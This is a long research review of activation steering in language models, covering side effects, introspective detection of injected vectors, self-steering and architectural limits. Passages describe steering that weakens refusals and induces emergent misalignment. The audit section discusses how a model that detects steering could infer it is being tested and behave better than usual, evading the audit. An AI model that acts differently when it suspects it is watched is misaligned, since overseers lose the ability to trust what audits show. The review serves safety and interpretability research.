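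The study covered five steering methods and four models with up to 8 billion parameters, and no method avoided the problem. Adding examples of the behaviour to be preserved didn't solve it. More generally, steering for a harmless aim can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests, even if the model still passes ordinary refusal tests.

The most severe results come from vectors derived from bad examples. Earlier research found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, report that steering with such vectors can have the same effect. They tested six models on two sets of harmful requests and counted only harmful answers that were also coherent. The unsteered models gave such answers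 to 0 to 4% of requests, and the steered models to 11 to 62%. In every model, steering had a larger effect than the corresponding fine-tuning.

Vectors derived from secure examples produced no comparable increase, so this isn't a risk of steering in general. It seems more relevant to someone who reuses a vector of unknown origin than to someone who steers a model to be more cheerful. The tests also used direct requests for harmful help, which models in the earlier fine-tuning research could still refuse while giving misaligned answers to open-ended questions. Cao and colleagues therefore measured something closer to a broad loss of refusal than to a change in the model's values.

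The effect also disappeared at high strengths, but only because the model could hardly produce a readable answer. In one model, the share of coherent harmful answers rose from 0.3% at the lowest strength tested to 37% at a moderate one, then fell to 0% at the highest. By then, average coherence had dropped from 94 out of 100 to 4, and only 4 of 313 answers were coherent enough to count.

### How text quality breaks down

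Stronger steering often does little damage to the rest of the output, up to a point. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered a model towards seven kinds of question. For five of them, the questions matched the target better as the strength increased, while fluency and format stayed good. Larger strengths then damaged the text. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) found a similar limit when steering for fear, sadness and lower toxicity. The intended effect levelled off as repetition became much worse.

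Researchers often measure this damage by perplexity, which is how surprising a model finds a text. They usually take the steered text and give it to the unsteered model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · [log p₁ + … + log p_T])

Here p₁ to p_T are the probabilities that the unsteered model assigns to the T tokens, each based on the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, and if each has a probability of 1/8, it is 8. Repetitive text can still have low perplexity, because a sentence becomes easy to predict after it has appeared several times. When choosing their steering ranges, Ong and colleagues allowed perplexity to rise by at most 20% and required enough of the text to be unique.

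Knowledge tests can also miss the damage. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards and away from six personas, such as humorous or sycophantic, and had another model rate the answers for coherence. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For five of the six personas, MMLU scores fell by no more than 0.5%, even at steering strengths that made the rated answers incoherent. This is probably because a multiple-choice question needs only one letter, whereas in a long answer every strange word becomes part of the input for the next one.

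Perplexity didn't reliably track the collapse either, and scores on an instruction-following test fell too late to give a warning. Coherence fell earlier and faster when the researchers pushed a model towards an unusual persona than when they pushed it back towards neutral behaviour. A strength that is safe in one direction may therefore be too high in the other.

There is reason for some caution about Goyal and Daumé's finding that steering mostly preserves general abilities, because they relied on perplexity, MMLU and a set of maths word problems, and only the word problems need a worked answer. Even with these tests, they found one clear failure, a trained vector that lowered Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score from 62% to 33%.

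In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 models. They also tested whether the side effects grew when the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English. The table shows some of their results for the smaller model. As in AxBench, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how relevant it was to the request, and how fluent it was.

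| Method | Gain in concept, English | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages | Loss of fluency, English | Loss of fluency, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

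Difference of means reduced relevance and fluency each by almost as much as it increased expression of the concept. In the other languages, the gain stayed at 0.31 while both losses more than doubled. A-PSR, which learns a direction and adjusts its strength at each token, made the answers express the concept more clearly than prompting did, but also made them less relevant.

When Yang and colleagues averaged eleven kinds of side effect, no steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did without causing larger side effects. The average gives every side effect equal weight, and the study used layer 20 for all methods that steer a single layer, which may not suit all of them. The result still fits the earlier comparisons, in which prompting usually did best, and shows that counting more side effects doesn't make steering look better.

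At low strengths, some steering vectors slightly improved scores unrelated to their purpose. Reversing the vector removed or reversed the gain, so the improvement came from the vector's particular direction and not just from a small disturbance to the model.

### How to reduce side effects

The cheapest remedy is to reject layers and other settings that change too much on ordinary prompts. Siu and colleagues do this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

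KL = p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + … + pₙ log(pₙ/qₙ)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the possible next tokens without steering, and q₁ to qₙ are their probabilities with it. If steering changes nothing, the divergence is 0. If it changes the probabilities of two tokens from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51. Without this check, steering was sometimes more effective, but entanglement rose in most cases and often more than doubled.

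The same measure can serve as a training target. In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) wanted to steer the model only on prompts that a classifier flagged as potentially problematic. Because classifiers make mistakes, the model would also be steered on some harmless prompts. Before steering, they therefore trained the model to keep the divergence between its steered and unsteered predictions low on harmless prompts. They report that this reduced side effects while preserving the benefits of steering. But people often use steering to avoid training the model, which this method requires, and a new vector might well require more training.

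Conditional steering, which applies the vector only to prompts that meet a condition, can help without retraining the model, though it doesn't make the vector itself more precise. In tests by Siu and colleagues, it usually kept the intended effect and reduced entanglement compared with steering every prompt without the KL check. It did poorly for bias, probably because the bias questions looked too much like the ordinary prompts used to set the threshold, so the vector was switched on too often. On Llama-3.1-8B, conditional steering against hallucination still made the model much more biased and less moral on the tests.

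We can try to make steering more precise by removing the part of the steering vector that points along a direction we want to protect. If the steering vector is (1, 1, 0) and the protected direction is (0, 1, 0), this leaves (1, 0, 0). Goyal and Daumé found that a method of this kind gave a better balance than most, but misleading inputs still caused problems. The work on forecasting suggests one reason, which is that two directions at right angles in one layer may not stay at right angles in later layers. If later layers turn (1, 0, 0) into (1, 0.5, 0), steering still affects the protected direction.

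Other remedies are meant to keep activations within their normal range. *A Coin Flip Per Token* limits how far an activation can move along the steering vector, then restores the activation's original length. In the earlier three-number example, steering (1, 0, 2) at a strength of 3 gives (4, 3, 2), and restoring the length gives about (1.7, 1.2, 0.8). The paper reports that the two corrections together consistently improve fluency. A drawback of restoring the length is that it also shrinks the third entry, which is unrelated to the steering vector, from 2 to about 0.8.

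It may also be possible to build new models that steering disrupts less, though this doesn't help with existing ones. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) describes a transformer whose layers keep only the strongest entries of a sparse code, which may discard some of the unnatural activity that steering introduces. As steering became stronger, its text lost fluency more slowly than an ordinary transformer's. Its best concept score was also somewhat higher, about 0.23 against 0.18.

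The most promising remedy for existing models may be to steer a few attention heads instead of the whole residual stream. Izawa and colleagues suspected that steering the residual stream also amplifies unrelated information, because the stream contains the output of every earlier layer. To find the source of a persona, they compared its difference-of-means vector from layer to layer. The vector's direction changed sharply after the attention block in layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B, then stayed much the same.

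They next scored every head in that block by the dot product of its contribution with the block's total. If three heads contribute (3, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), the total is (2, 1) and their scores are 6, 1 and −2. The first head contributes most to the total, while the third reduces it. In each model, the same three heads scored highest for all six personas. In Qwen, switching off the high-scoring heads sharply weakened the personas, even when the prompt included instructions to adopt them, but left coherence and MMLU scores stable.

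The researchers compared places to steer by the average persona score each allowed while coherence stayed at 80 out of 100 or higher. When they steered Qwen to be humorous, this score was 60.7 with the three heads and 17.8 with the residual stream after the MLP block, the usual place to steer. Steering the three heads worked best in 11 of 12 tests on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama.

The three exceptions on Llama all involved strengthening harmful traits such as sycophancy. In those cases, steering the residual stream just after attention worked better. Larger models and models with different architectures also had such heads, but they were spread over several layers. The method may therefore need more heads and more searching in the models people are most likely to use.

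## Can a model notice or counteract a signal injected into it?

Large language models can sometimes report that someone has added a vector to their activations, and fine-tuning can make them much better at it. Counteracting the vector is harder. Even the model that recovered most often in the middle of an answer did so less than 4% of the time, and training models to detect steering made them no better at resisting it. Models can also steer themselves if researchers give them a tool for it, but so far this hasn't helped them.

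### Reporting an injected concept

The standard test comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which Anthropic first published in October 2025. Lindsey told Claude models that researchers could inject "thoughts" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. On some trials he added a steering vector for a concept, a method he calls concept injection. He made the vector for "dust", for example, by taking the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about dust" and subtracting the average activation for other words.

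A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought and named the right concept. The claim also had to come before the concept word, because a model that had already started writing about the injected concept could work out the answer from its own text.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, succeeded on about 20% of trials. Without an injection, none of the released models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials. Lindsey measured the 20% rate at the layer and strength that worked best, so it is closer to an upper limit than to the rate one should expect for an arbitrary vector. The model often denied noticing anything while the vector visibly affected its words. With "ocean" injected, one reply was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

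Several variants of the models that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals often raised false alarms, claiming to detect a thought when there was none. So did base models, which have had no training as assistants. No base model named the right concept more often than it raised a false alarm.

Lindsey tested whether the vectors just make the model more likely to say yes by asking unrelated questions that it normally answers with no. The injections didn't increase its yes answers. But the explanation at the start of the prompt mattered a lot. When he left it out and just asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies showed any sign of awareness of the injected concept.

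### Noticing something without knowing what

Lindsey thinks naming the concept is the less surprising part, since a steered model tends to talk about the concept anyway. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested this idea with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At its best layer for detection, Qwen claimed to detect an injection on 54% of coherent trials. It named the right concept on at most 14% of coherent trials at any layer. When it named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time.

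If the model could read the content of the injection, its wrong guesses should be related to the injected concept, but "apple" is unrelated to most of the concepts. The model also mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection stopped before its reply began. So the model seems to detect something unusual and then guess, often correctly only because the vector is still pushing it towards the right word.

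Part of Qwen's apparent ability to notice an injection is a tendency to agree with strange suggestions. Lederman and Mahowald asked it whether it had received an injection, along with similarly worded questions whose correct answer was no. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had. At one of the better layers for detection, it claimed to feel as though it had hands 29% of the time and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow 16% of the time. It reported its own injection more often than that at the same layer, so some real detection seems to remain.

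In smaller models, apparent detection of an injected signal may be only a general shift towards answering yes. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compared the question about injected thoughts with questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater?" on Llama-3.1-8B, and found that this shift explained the whole effect. The paper notes that this may not apply to much larger models.

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence against this explanation for larger models in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. They found that open models detected injections at moderate rates with no false alarms, and traced this detection to a two-stage circuit. Some features soon after the injection respond to disturbances in many directions and suppress later features that make the model answer no by default. Base models lack this circuit, and they found that detection was strongest when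 the model was playing its trained assistant role.

This is more than a vector that happens to point towards "yes", but it is compatible with Lederman and Mahowald's view, because a circuit can respond to many kinds of disturbance without identifying any of them. It may also explain their finding that when the models answered "no", the middle layers often favoured "yes" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than they did without an injection, before later layers reversed this. A denial is therefore weak evidence that nothing inside the model registered the vector.

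Injecting a concept can also affect whether a model accepts a word as its own. Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 what word came to mind as it read a sentence, but wrote the model's reply himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked about the word afterwards, the model usually called it an accident. If he had injected the "bread" vector while the model read the sentence, it more often claimed that it had meant to say "bread". Injecting the vector after the reply did not have this effect, so the model was evidently comparing the word with its earlier activations. This could be a fairly simple consistency check, in which attention detects a match between the two.

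### Training a model to detect steering

Training makes detection much more reliable. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) used LoRA to fine-tune seven open models on injections of 500 concepts. The training data also included prompts that suggested a concept other than the injected one, injections of random noise, and prompts with no injection. They tested the models on 121 new concepts. The table shows results, in percent, for the five models they also tested for resistance.

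| Model | Detected injection, before training | Detected injection, after | Named the concept, after | Steered to a wrong answer, before | Steered to a wrong answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9 | 95.5 | 71.2 | 21.2 | 34.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0 | 90.8 | 78.2 | 14.1 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6 | 85.5 | 71.4 | 24.2 | 28.6 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0 | 50.0 | 38.9 | 33.0 | 45.6 |
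| Llama 3 8B | 8.1 | 43.3 | 29.1 | 33.0 | 42.6 |

In the main test, no model produced a false alarm. Gemma did on 4 to 6% of trials without an injection in a separate test that used different token positions.

We can see why detection should be possible by treating it as a problem of picking a signal out of noise. Suppose activations vary between prompts in a bell-shaped way, and each entry varies independently with standard deviation s. If a detector knows the steering vector v and the activation to expect for the prompt, its task is as easy as this ratio is large:

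signal-to-noise ratio = α · √(v₁²/s₁² + v₂²/s₂² + …)

If an activation has two entries with standard deviations of 2 and 1, the vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2) at a strength of 3 each change one entry by 6. The ratio of that change to the entry's standard deviation is 3 for the first vector and 6 for the second. The vectors have the same length, but the second is easier to detect because the entry it changes normally varies less. The ratio also grows with strength. In Gemma, detection rose from 0% at a strength of 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2.

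The training taught the models to recognize one family of directions rather than to detect injected vectors in general. Fonseca Rivera and Africa had trained them on difference-of-means vectors, then tested them on vectors from other methods, all rescaled to the same length. The models detected about 90% or more of the vectors whose cosine with the difference of means was around 0.8 or higher, but only 1% of those from principal component analysis, which had a cosine of 0.29.

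Training the models to detect steering didn't help them resist it either. The last two columns of the table show results on 150 factual questions, asked while vectors pushed each model towards a particular wrong answer. After the training, every model gave that wrong answer more often than before.

The trained models stayed fluent under strong steering, while the original models often produced gibberish, which doesn't count as the wrong answer. At the highest strength, 55% of the replies from the original Qwen 2.5 32B were incoherent. The trained models therefore had more chances to give the wrong answer, so these results don't show that detecting a vector makes a model more vulnerable to it.

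The fine-tuning also damaged the models more generally. Gemma's score on maths word problems fell from 83% to 13%, and Qwen 2.5 32B's compliance with harmful requests rose from 1% to 23%, even without steering. A fairer test would compare the trained models with models given the same amount of unrelated fine-tuning. The results do show that a model can report a vector accurately without using that information to correct its answer. This is perhaps not very surprising, since the training didn't reward the models for correcting their answers.

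### Recovering in the middle of an answer

Some models recover from steering without special training. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, 2026) asked five models to explain everyday things, such as how to organise a closet, while steering them towards an unrelated subject. They steered with sparse autoencoder features, leaving out any that the question would naturally activate and favouring concrete subjects because drift towards those is easier to spot. They set each feature's strength so that first attempts at an answer scored about 30 out of 100.

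In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked how to calculate probability while being steered with a feature for human body positions. It began by discussing standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again with a mostly sensible explanation. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75. The steering vector was active throughout, and the second attempt still contained a stray reference to the physics of light.

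Another language model did the scoring. It split an answer into separate attempts only where the text explicitly started over, then scored each attempt for relevance. The main measure is

recovery rate = share of answers with a restart × share of those that improved

For Llama-3.3-70B, this was 7.4% × 51%, or 3.8%. The other four models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama and three Gemma 2 models, were all below 1%. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart. Vectors made from Wikipedia articles gave a rate of 3.6%, so the recoveries don't depend on sparse autoencoders. But only one model showed the effect clearly, so we can't tell whether size, architecture or training is responsible.

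A steered model that starts its answer over may be reacting to its disturbed activations, or it may only be noticing that its text is off topic. McKenzie and colleagues tested this by giving the same model, without steering, the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic answers as if it had written them. It started over in 7 to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of these restarts improved the answer. With steering on, the model restarted in only 2 to 3% of comparable cases, and about half of those restarts improved the answer.

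So the text alone is enough to trigger a restart, and the vector seems to make the problem harder to notice as well as harder to fix. We don't need to assume that the model detects the vector.

McKenzie and colleagues think that staying on topic after the restart is harder to explain. They compared the relevance of steered text in three situations, using 447 recoveries:

| Text before the scored passage | Average relevance |
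|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| On-topic text of the same length as the model's correction | 30.4 |
| The model's own restart | 54.5 |

On-topic text helped, because a model tends to continue on the same topic, but the text that came after the model's own restart was much better. The researchers suggest that about half of the improvement may need another explanation, such as internal resistance to the vector.

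But the comparison has a selection problem. A recovery is defined as a second attempt that scored higher than the first, so the last row contains only successes, while the continuations in the second row weren't filtered this way. A restart that mentions the original question may also be better context than ordinary on-topic text.

Some evidence suggests that particular internal features contribute to recovery. Switching off 26 features that respond differently to on-topic and off-topic answers lowered the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while switching off random features with similar activity didn't lower it. However, only some of the 26 were more active when the text was off topic. These features may have more to do with producing phrases like "wait" than with monitoring the vector.

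An instruction to stop and get back on track after noticing a digression had a much larger effect, raising the recovery rate to 14.8%. Fine-tuning the smaller Llama model on examples of self-correction also made it restart more often, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed.

### Compensating without noticing

A network can also counteract a change without any visible correction. In 2023, McGrath and co-workers reported that later layers partly compensate when researchers remove an earlier one. They called this the Hydra effect, and it is also known as self-repair.

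Self-repair can happen without the network detecting damage. Suppose one layer adds 2 to the score of some word, and a later layer always subtracts half of whatever the first one added, leaving a score of 1. Removing the first layer lowers the score by only 1, because the subtraction disappears too. The same arrangement would halve a steering vector of size 2 pointing in that direction, without the later layer detecting that anything had been injected.

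The recovery rate counts only explicit restarts, so it would miss this kind of compensation. McKenzie and colleagues tried to measure recoveries without explicit restarts using a second automatic judge, but it wasn't reliable. Answers it rated 8 or more out of 10 for improvement averaged 3.3 from a human. They also cite work on Llama 2 in which steering became less effective as models grew, which would fit with larger models compensating more. But the *Science* study found larger models more steerable, so whether they compensate more is far from settled.

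### Models that steer themselves

Animals regulate their own neuromodulators by feedback, but a language model normally has no control over its steering vectors. In *Machinic Psychopharmacology* (Black and Bloom, 2026), the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) let two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, call 40 steering vectors as tools and choose the dose. The vectors covered emotions, ways of thinking such as "focused", real and fictional drugs, and a few oddities such as "goblins". Black and Bloom made the vectors from stories, much as Anthropic made its emotion vectors.

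They warn that they ran most of the experiments in two or three days at a hackathon, relied heavily on AI-written code, and expect some of the work to be rough. They later credited an earlier, similar experiment on the model Kimi K2.

The most careful part of the study tested whether a model could identify which vector had been injected into it. The researchers hid the vector's name and scripted the model's side of the conversation, with a blank placeholder in place of its reply, so the text contained no clues to the vector's identity. After switching the vector off, they asked the model to choose from ten descriptions and recorded the probability it gave the correct one.

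After the vector is turned off, traces of it remain in the KV cache, where a transformer stores information about earlier tokens for attention to use. In the cached condition, the model could use these traces. In the uncached condition, the researchers removed them but kept the text the same. *Latent Introspection* (2026) had used much the same approach to inject concepts without letting a model write anything while steered.

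The cache raised the probability of the correct answer by 8.2 percentage points in Qwen3-8B and 14.3 points in Qwen3-32B. For the 14.3-point gain, the prompt included a short essay arguing that language models can introspect, which accounted for about 4.5 of those points. Scores without the cache were close to the 10% expected from guessing, so even with the cache, Qwen3-32B gave the correct answer a probability of only about 25%.

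This shows that information about the vector survives and can influence a later answer, but not that the model recognises a change in its own state. Traces of a "calm" vector might make the word "calm" more likely when it appears among the options. The researchers had also chosen each vector's dose partly by finding the dose at which the models identified it best, which probably raised the scores.

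When the models could freely choose which steering tools to call, both mostly picked "creative", "focused" and "curious". In a placebo version, the tools did nothing, but the models still often acted intoxicated, so their descriptions of a vector's effects are poor evidence that it had any. Qwen3-8B chose unpleasant vectors such as "melancholic" about three times as often with real steering as with the placebo. This might be a preference, or steering may have directly changed which tool names the model wrote, since it affects all of the model's output.

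The models showed no sign of using the vectors to perform better. In about 1,000 runs on ordinary maths problems where steering was optional, they never steered themselves. When the researchers required them to, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by up to 42 points, while Qwen3-32B's hardly changed.

Qwen3-8B did use the tools when a simulated user kept rejecting its answers. It steered itself in up to 68% of these conversations, and the rate varied with the user's tone, from around 10% for a neutral user to 70% for a sarcastic one. One of the vectors it chose most often was "dumbed_down", which it had never picked in free play. A model's first choice can't depend on how a vector affects it, because none has been applied yet, so this behaviour may not be self-medication. The model may just be continuing the conversation the way a story about a frustrated character might go.

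A model can also change its activations without a tool. When Lindsey told Claude models to think about aquariums while copying out an unrelated sentence, their activations moved towards the "aquariums" vector. The shift was smaller when he told them not to think about aquariums. This ability probably uses the same mechanism as preparing to write about a subject, and it is much more limited than choosing a useful internal state for a task.

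### Can audits still rely on steering?

Developers use steering in audits partly because they assume the model can't detect it. For example, researchers have steered models that can recognise tests so that they behave as they would in normal use. If a model could detect the steering vector, it might infer that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

A model could spoil an audit in this way only if it noticed the vector without being asked, connected it with testing and changed its behaviour as a result. None of these studies shows a model doing all three. Lindsey's models rarely noticed anything unless he had explained the experiment, and the models that Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained did nothing useful with what they detected. The assumption still seems reasonable for most current audits, but it now needs checking, especially since a short round of fine-tuning made detection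 reliable.

A model can read its own strange output and react to it without any access to its activations, as the prefilling experiment showed, and this is probably the more immediate problem. Auditors can reduce the risk by using the lowest steering strength that works and by checking transcripts for restarts or comments about odd behaviour.

Asking the model whether it noticed the vector isn't enough, because the middle layers can register an injection that the model then denies. A better check is to repeat the audit with control vectors like those in SteerCheck and see whether they also improve the model's behaviour. A vector made in a different way could also get past a detector trained on one family of directions, provided that it still produces the intended behaviour.

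## What limits does the construction of the network set?

A transformer's architecture limits how strong, precise and lasting a steering vector's effect can be. Each layer rescales activations before processing them, so a very strong vector shrinks the contribution of the rest of the activation. Directions in the model's activation space overlap, so steering along one also shifts the activation along others. A single vector can also change the model's behavior in far fewer ways than training can, and once it is no longer added, only indirect traces of it remain.

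### Normalisation caps the effect of a vector

Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 all use a form of normalisation called RMSNorm, which *Angular Steering* writes as

h̄ = (h / RMS(h)) ⊙ g, with RMS(h) = √((h₁² + … + h_d²) / d)

The division gives every activation the same length, √d. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and g is a list of factors that stay fixed after training. A layer's input therefore depends on the direction of the activation and hardly at all on its length.

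Suppose an activation has length 100 and someone adds a steering vector at right angles to it. By Pythagoras' theorem, a steering vector of length 10 gives a total length of √(100² + 10²), or about 100.5. The table shows the length of each part after rescaling the total to length 1, so the squares of the two lengths add up to 1.

| Length of steering vector | Steering vector after rescaling | Original activation after rescaling | Angle turned |
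|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.995 | 5.7° |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 45° |
| 1,000 | 0.995 | 0.10 | 84.3° |

The vector's share grows almost in proportion to its length at first, then levels off. Doubling the vector's length from 1,000 to 2,000 raises its share only from 0.995 to 0.999, but halves what remains of the original activation from 0.10 to 0.05. Past a certain strength, more steering adds almost nothing to the behaviour and mostly removes information about the text. This probably explains part of the breakdown in fluency that researchers have measured at high strengths.

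A very long steering vector also weakens the effect of later layers. Normalisation applies only to the copy of the residual stream that a layer reads, while the stream keeps its full length. If steering makes the stream ten times longer, a later layer's output of the usual size changes the stream's direction only about a tenth as much.

In practice, steering vectors are rarely at exact right angles to the activation. The part that points the same way as the activation only makes it longer, which has no direct effect on what the next layer computes. The same is true of doubling the whole residual stream vector. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) makes the same point about single entries of the stream, which can become very large during training without much changing the next layer's computation.

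### The same vector counts for less in later layers

Activations in the residual stream usually get longer with depth. If the activation has length 400 in a later layer, a perpendicular vector of length 10 has a share of 0.025 after rescaling, a quarter of what it had before. The vector would need a length of 40 to change the activation's direction by the same amount as before.

The stream grows because each layer adds a vector to it. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) supposes that these vectors are independent and have length 1. The total then has a length of about √L after L layers, or 4 after 16 layers and 8 after 64. Real streams grow faster because later layers write longer vectors, which they need to have as much influence as earlier ones. The stream also grows faster if the layers' outputs point in similar directions. According to *Scaling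 Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026), this can make growth roughly proportional to the number of layers early in training.

*Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the stream's growth has an exponential upper limit. For example, growth of 5% per layer would make the stream about 23 times longer over 64 layers. The proof does not show that real models come close to this limit.

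Measurements show a less regular pattern. Dang and Ngo (2026) found in *Selective Steering* that activations in Qwen2.5-7B grew quickly in the early layers, levelled off in the middle and grew sharply again near the output. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that in Llama 3.1 70B, each layer's contribution relative to the residual stream drops sharply near the middle and stays low until the last few layers.

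Growth also depends on the network's design. *LayerRoPE* (2026) lists several ways to limit it, such as dividing each layer's normalised input by a number that increases with depth, or normalising each layer's output as well as its input. A steering strength that works well for one layer or model is therefore a poor guide to the right strength for another.

The problem is smaller for a difference of means computed at the layer where it will be used. If all the activations there are four times as long, so are the differences between them. The weakening mainly occurs when people rescale the vector to length 1 or move it to another layer without adjusting its strength.

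Activation lengths within a layer are often similar. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard deviation of activation length at the last token of each prompt was only 2.5 to 7.3% of the mean in four models. Lengths vary much more in Gemma 2, and the activation at the first token of a prompt can have a very different length from the rest. One steering strength can therefore suit most inputs in some models, but not in all.

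### Rotation instead of addition

Since layers respond to the direction of an activation, one could steer by setting an angle instead of a strength. *Angular Steering* does this within a plane in activation space. One axis is a difference-of-means vector, and the other comes from how that vector changes between layers. The method leaves the part of the activation outside the plane unchanged.

Addition followed by normalisation also rotates the activation, as the angles in the table show. It turns the activation towards the steering vector but never past it, whereas projection always leaves the activation at 90° to the vector. Steering by rotation can reach any angle. In one test of refusal, Qwen2.5-7B refused a harmful request at 20°, answered indirectly at 100°, complied at 200°, and refused but offered a harmless alternative at 300°.

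Angular Steering's original formula sets the activation's angle within the plane to a chosen value, while Dang and Ngo's proposed correction turns the activation by a chosen amount. Dang and Ngo argue that the original formula changes the activation's length, but the two formulas apparently have the same effect on length. The table applies both to (3, 4, 12), which has length 13 and whose first two entries are its coordinates in the plane.

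| Method | Angle of 0° | Angle of 90° |
|---|---|---|
| Original: set the angle | (5, 0, 12) | (0, 5, 12) |
| Correction: turn by the angle | (3, 4, 12) | (−4, 3, 12) |

All four results have length 13. Dang and Ngo's counterexample is an angle of 0°, where the original formula changes the activation but not its length. In practice, the original formula gives every input the same angle within the plane, while the correction preserves the differences between inputs.

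Dang and Ngo do report steadier text. Their method stayed within their perplexity limit in eight models, while Angular Steering often exceeded it, especially in small models. However, they also steered only the layers where harmful and harmless prompts fall on opposite sides of zero along the steering direction. This choice may well explain the improvement better than any difference in length.

It isn't clear that steering should preserve an activation's length. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) separated the effects of angle and length in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Probes given only an activation's direction did about as well as probes given the whole activation, while probes given only its length did little better than chance.

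They then steered with

y = βr(γs + √(1 − γ²)u)

Here r is the activation's original length, s is the steering direction, and u is the direction of the part of the activation perpendicular to s. γ sets the cosine between the steered activation and s, and β sets the length. When γ was 0.7, raising β from 1 to 1.2 cut perplexity, which measures how well the steered model predicts ordinary Wikipedia text, by a factor of about 1.8. The scores for the target behaviour changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points across the lengths tested.

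Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more capacity for other information. But the next layer normalises the activation, so its input is the same whether β is 1 or 1.2. The difference must arise when later layers add their outputs to the stream. Suppose an activation of length 100 starts at right angles to s. Rotating it to a cosine of 0.7 with s shrinks its original content to 71, or to 86 if β is 1.2. Reaching the same angle by addition keeps the full 100 and increases the total length to 140. Later layers add outputs of roughly the usual size, so they probably outweigh the original content more easily when it has shrunk.

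This fits another of their results, in which adding a vector harmed perplexity and general knowledge less than pure rotation to the same large angle. But when they added a vector at a fixed strength, restoring the original length afterwards made little difference. They tested only one layer in each model, three quarters of the way through, so the best length at other layers is unknown.

### Overlapping directions

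Superposition affects both rotation and addition. A space with 4,096 dimensions can hold only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, so if a model uses 100,000 directions, most of them must overlap with others.

The cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions averages zero, with a typical size of 1/√4,096 = 1/64. Pushing an activation by 10 along one direction therefore typically moves it by about 10/64 = 0.16 along any other. The largest of n such movements is roughly √(2 ln n) times the typical one. For 100,000 directions this factor is 4.8, so the largest movement is about 0.75 (a slight overestimate).

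Movements this small may do no harm. A unit that detects one of these directions and has a bias of −1 still outputs zero after a movement of 0.75. But a push of 100 moves a typical direction by 1.6 and the worst affected by about 7.5, which is enough to activate many units that should have stayed at zero. So even if the directions were random, strong steering could cause many more side effects than weak steering.

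The directions in a real model aren't random. Related concepts often have similar directions, and if two directions have a cosine of 0.3, a push of 10 along one produces a movement of 3 along the other, nearly 20 times the random figure. But training may have separated directions whose overlap would cause mistakes. The calculation is more useful as a baseline than as a forecast, particularly since later layers transform the overlaps and the measured side effects don't follow cosines closely.

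*Angular Steering* predicts less interference because its method changes the activation only within a plane. This protects every direction perpendicular to the plane, but the network uses more directions than it has dimensions, so most will have some component in the plane.

### How much biases alone can do

In principle, shifting units' thresholds is enough to make a network compute almost anything. Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024) proved in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* that a network with fixed random weights can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs to any desired accuracy when only its biases are trained. This holds with probability arbitrarily close to 1 if the hidden layer is wide enough.

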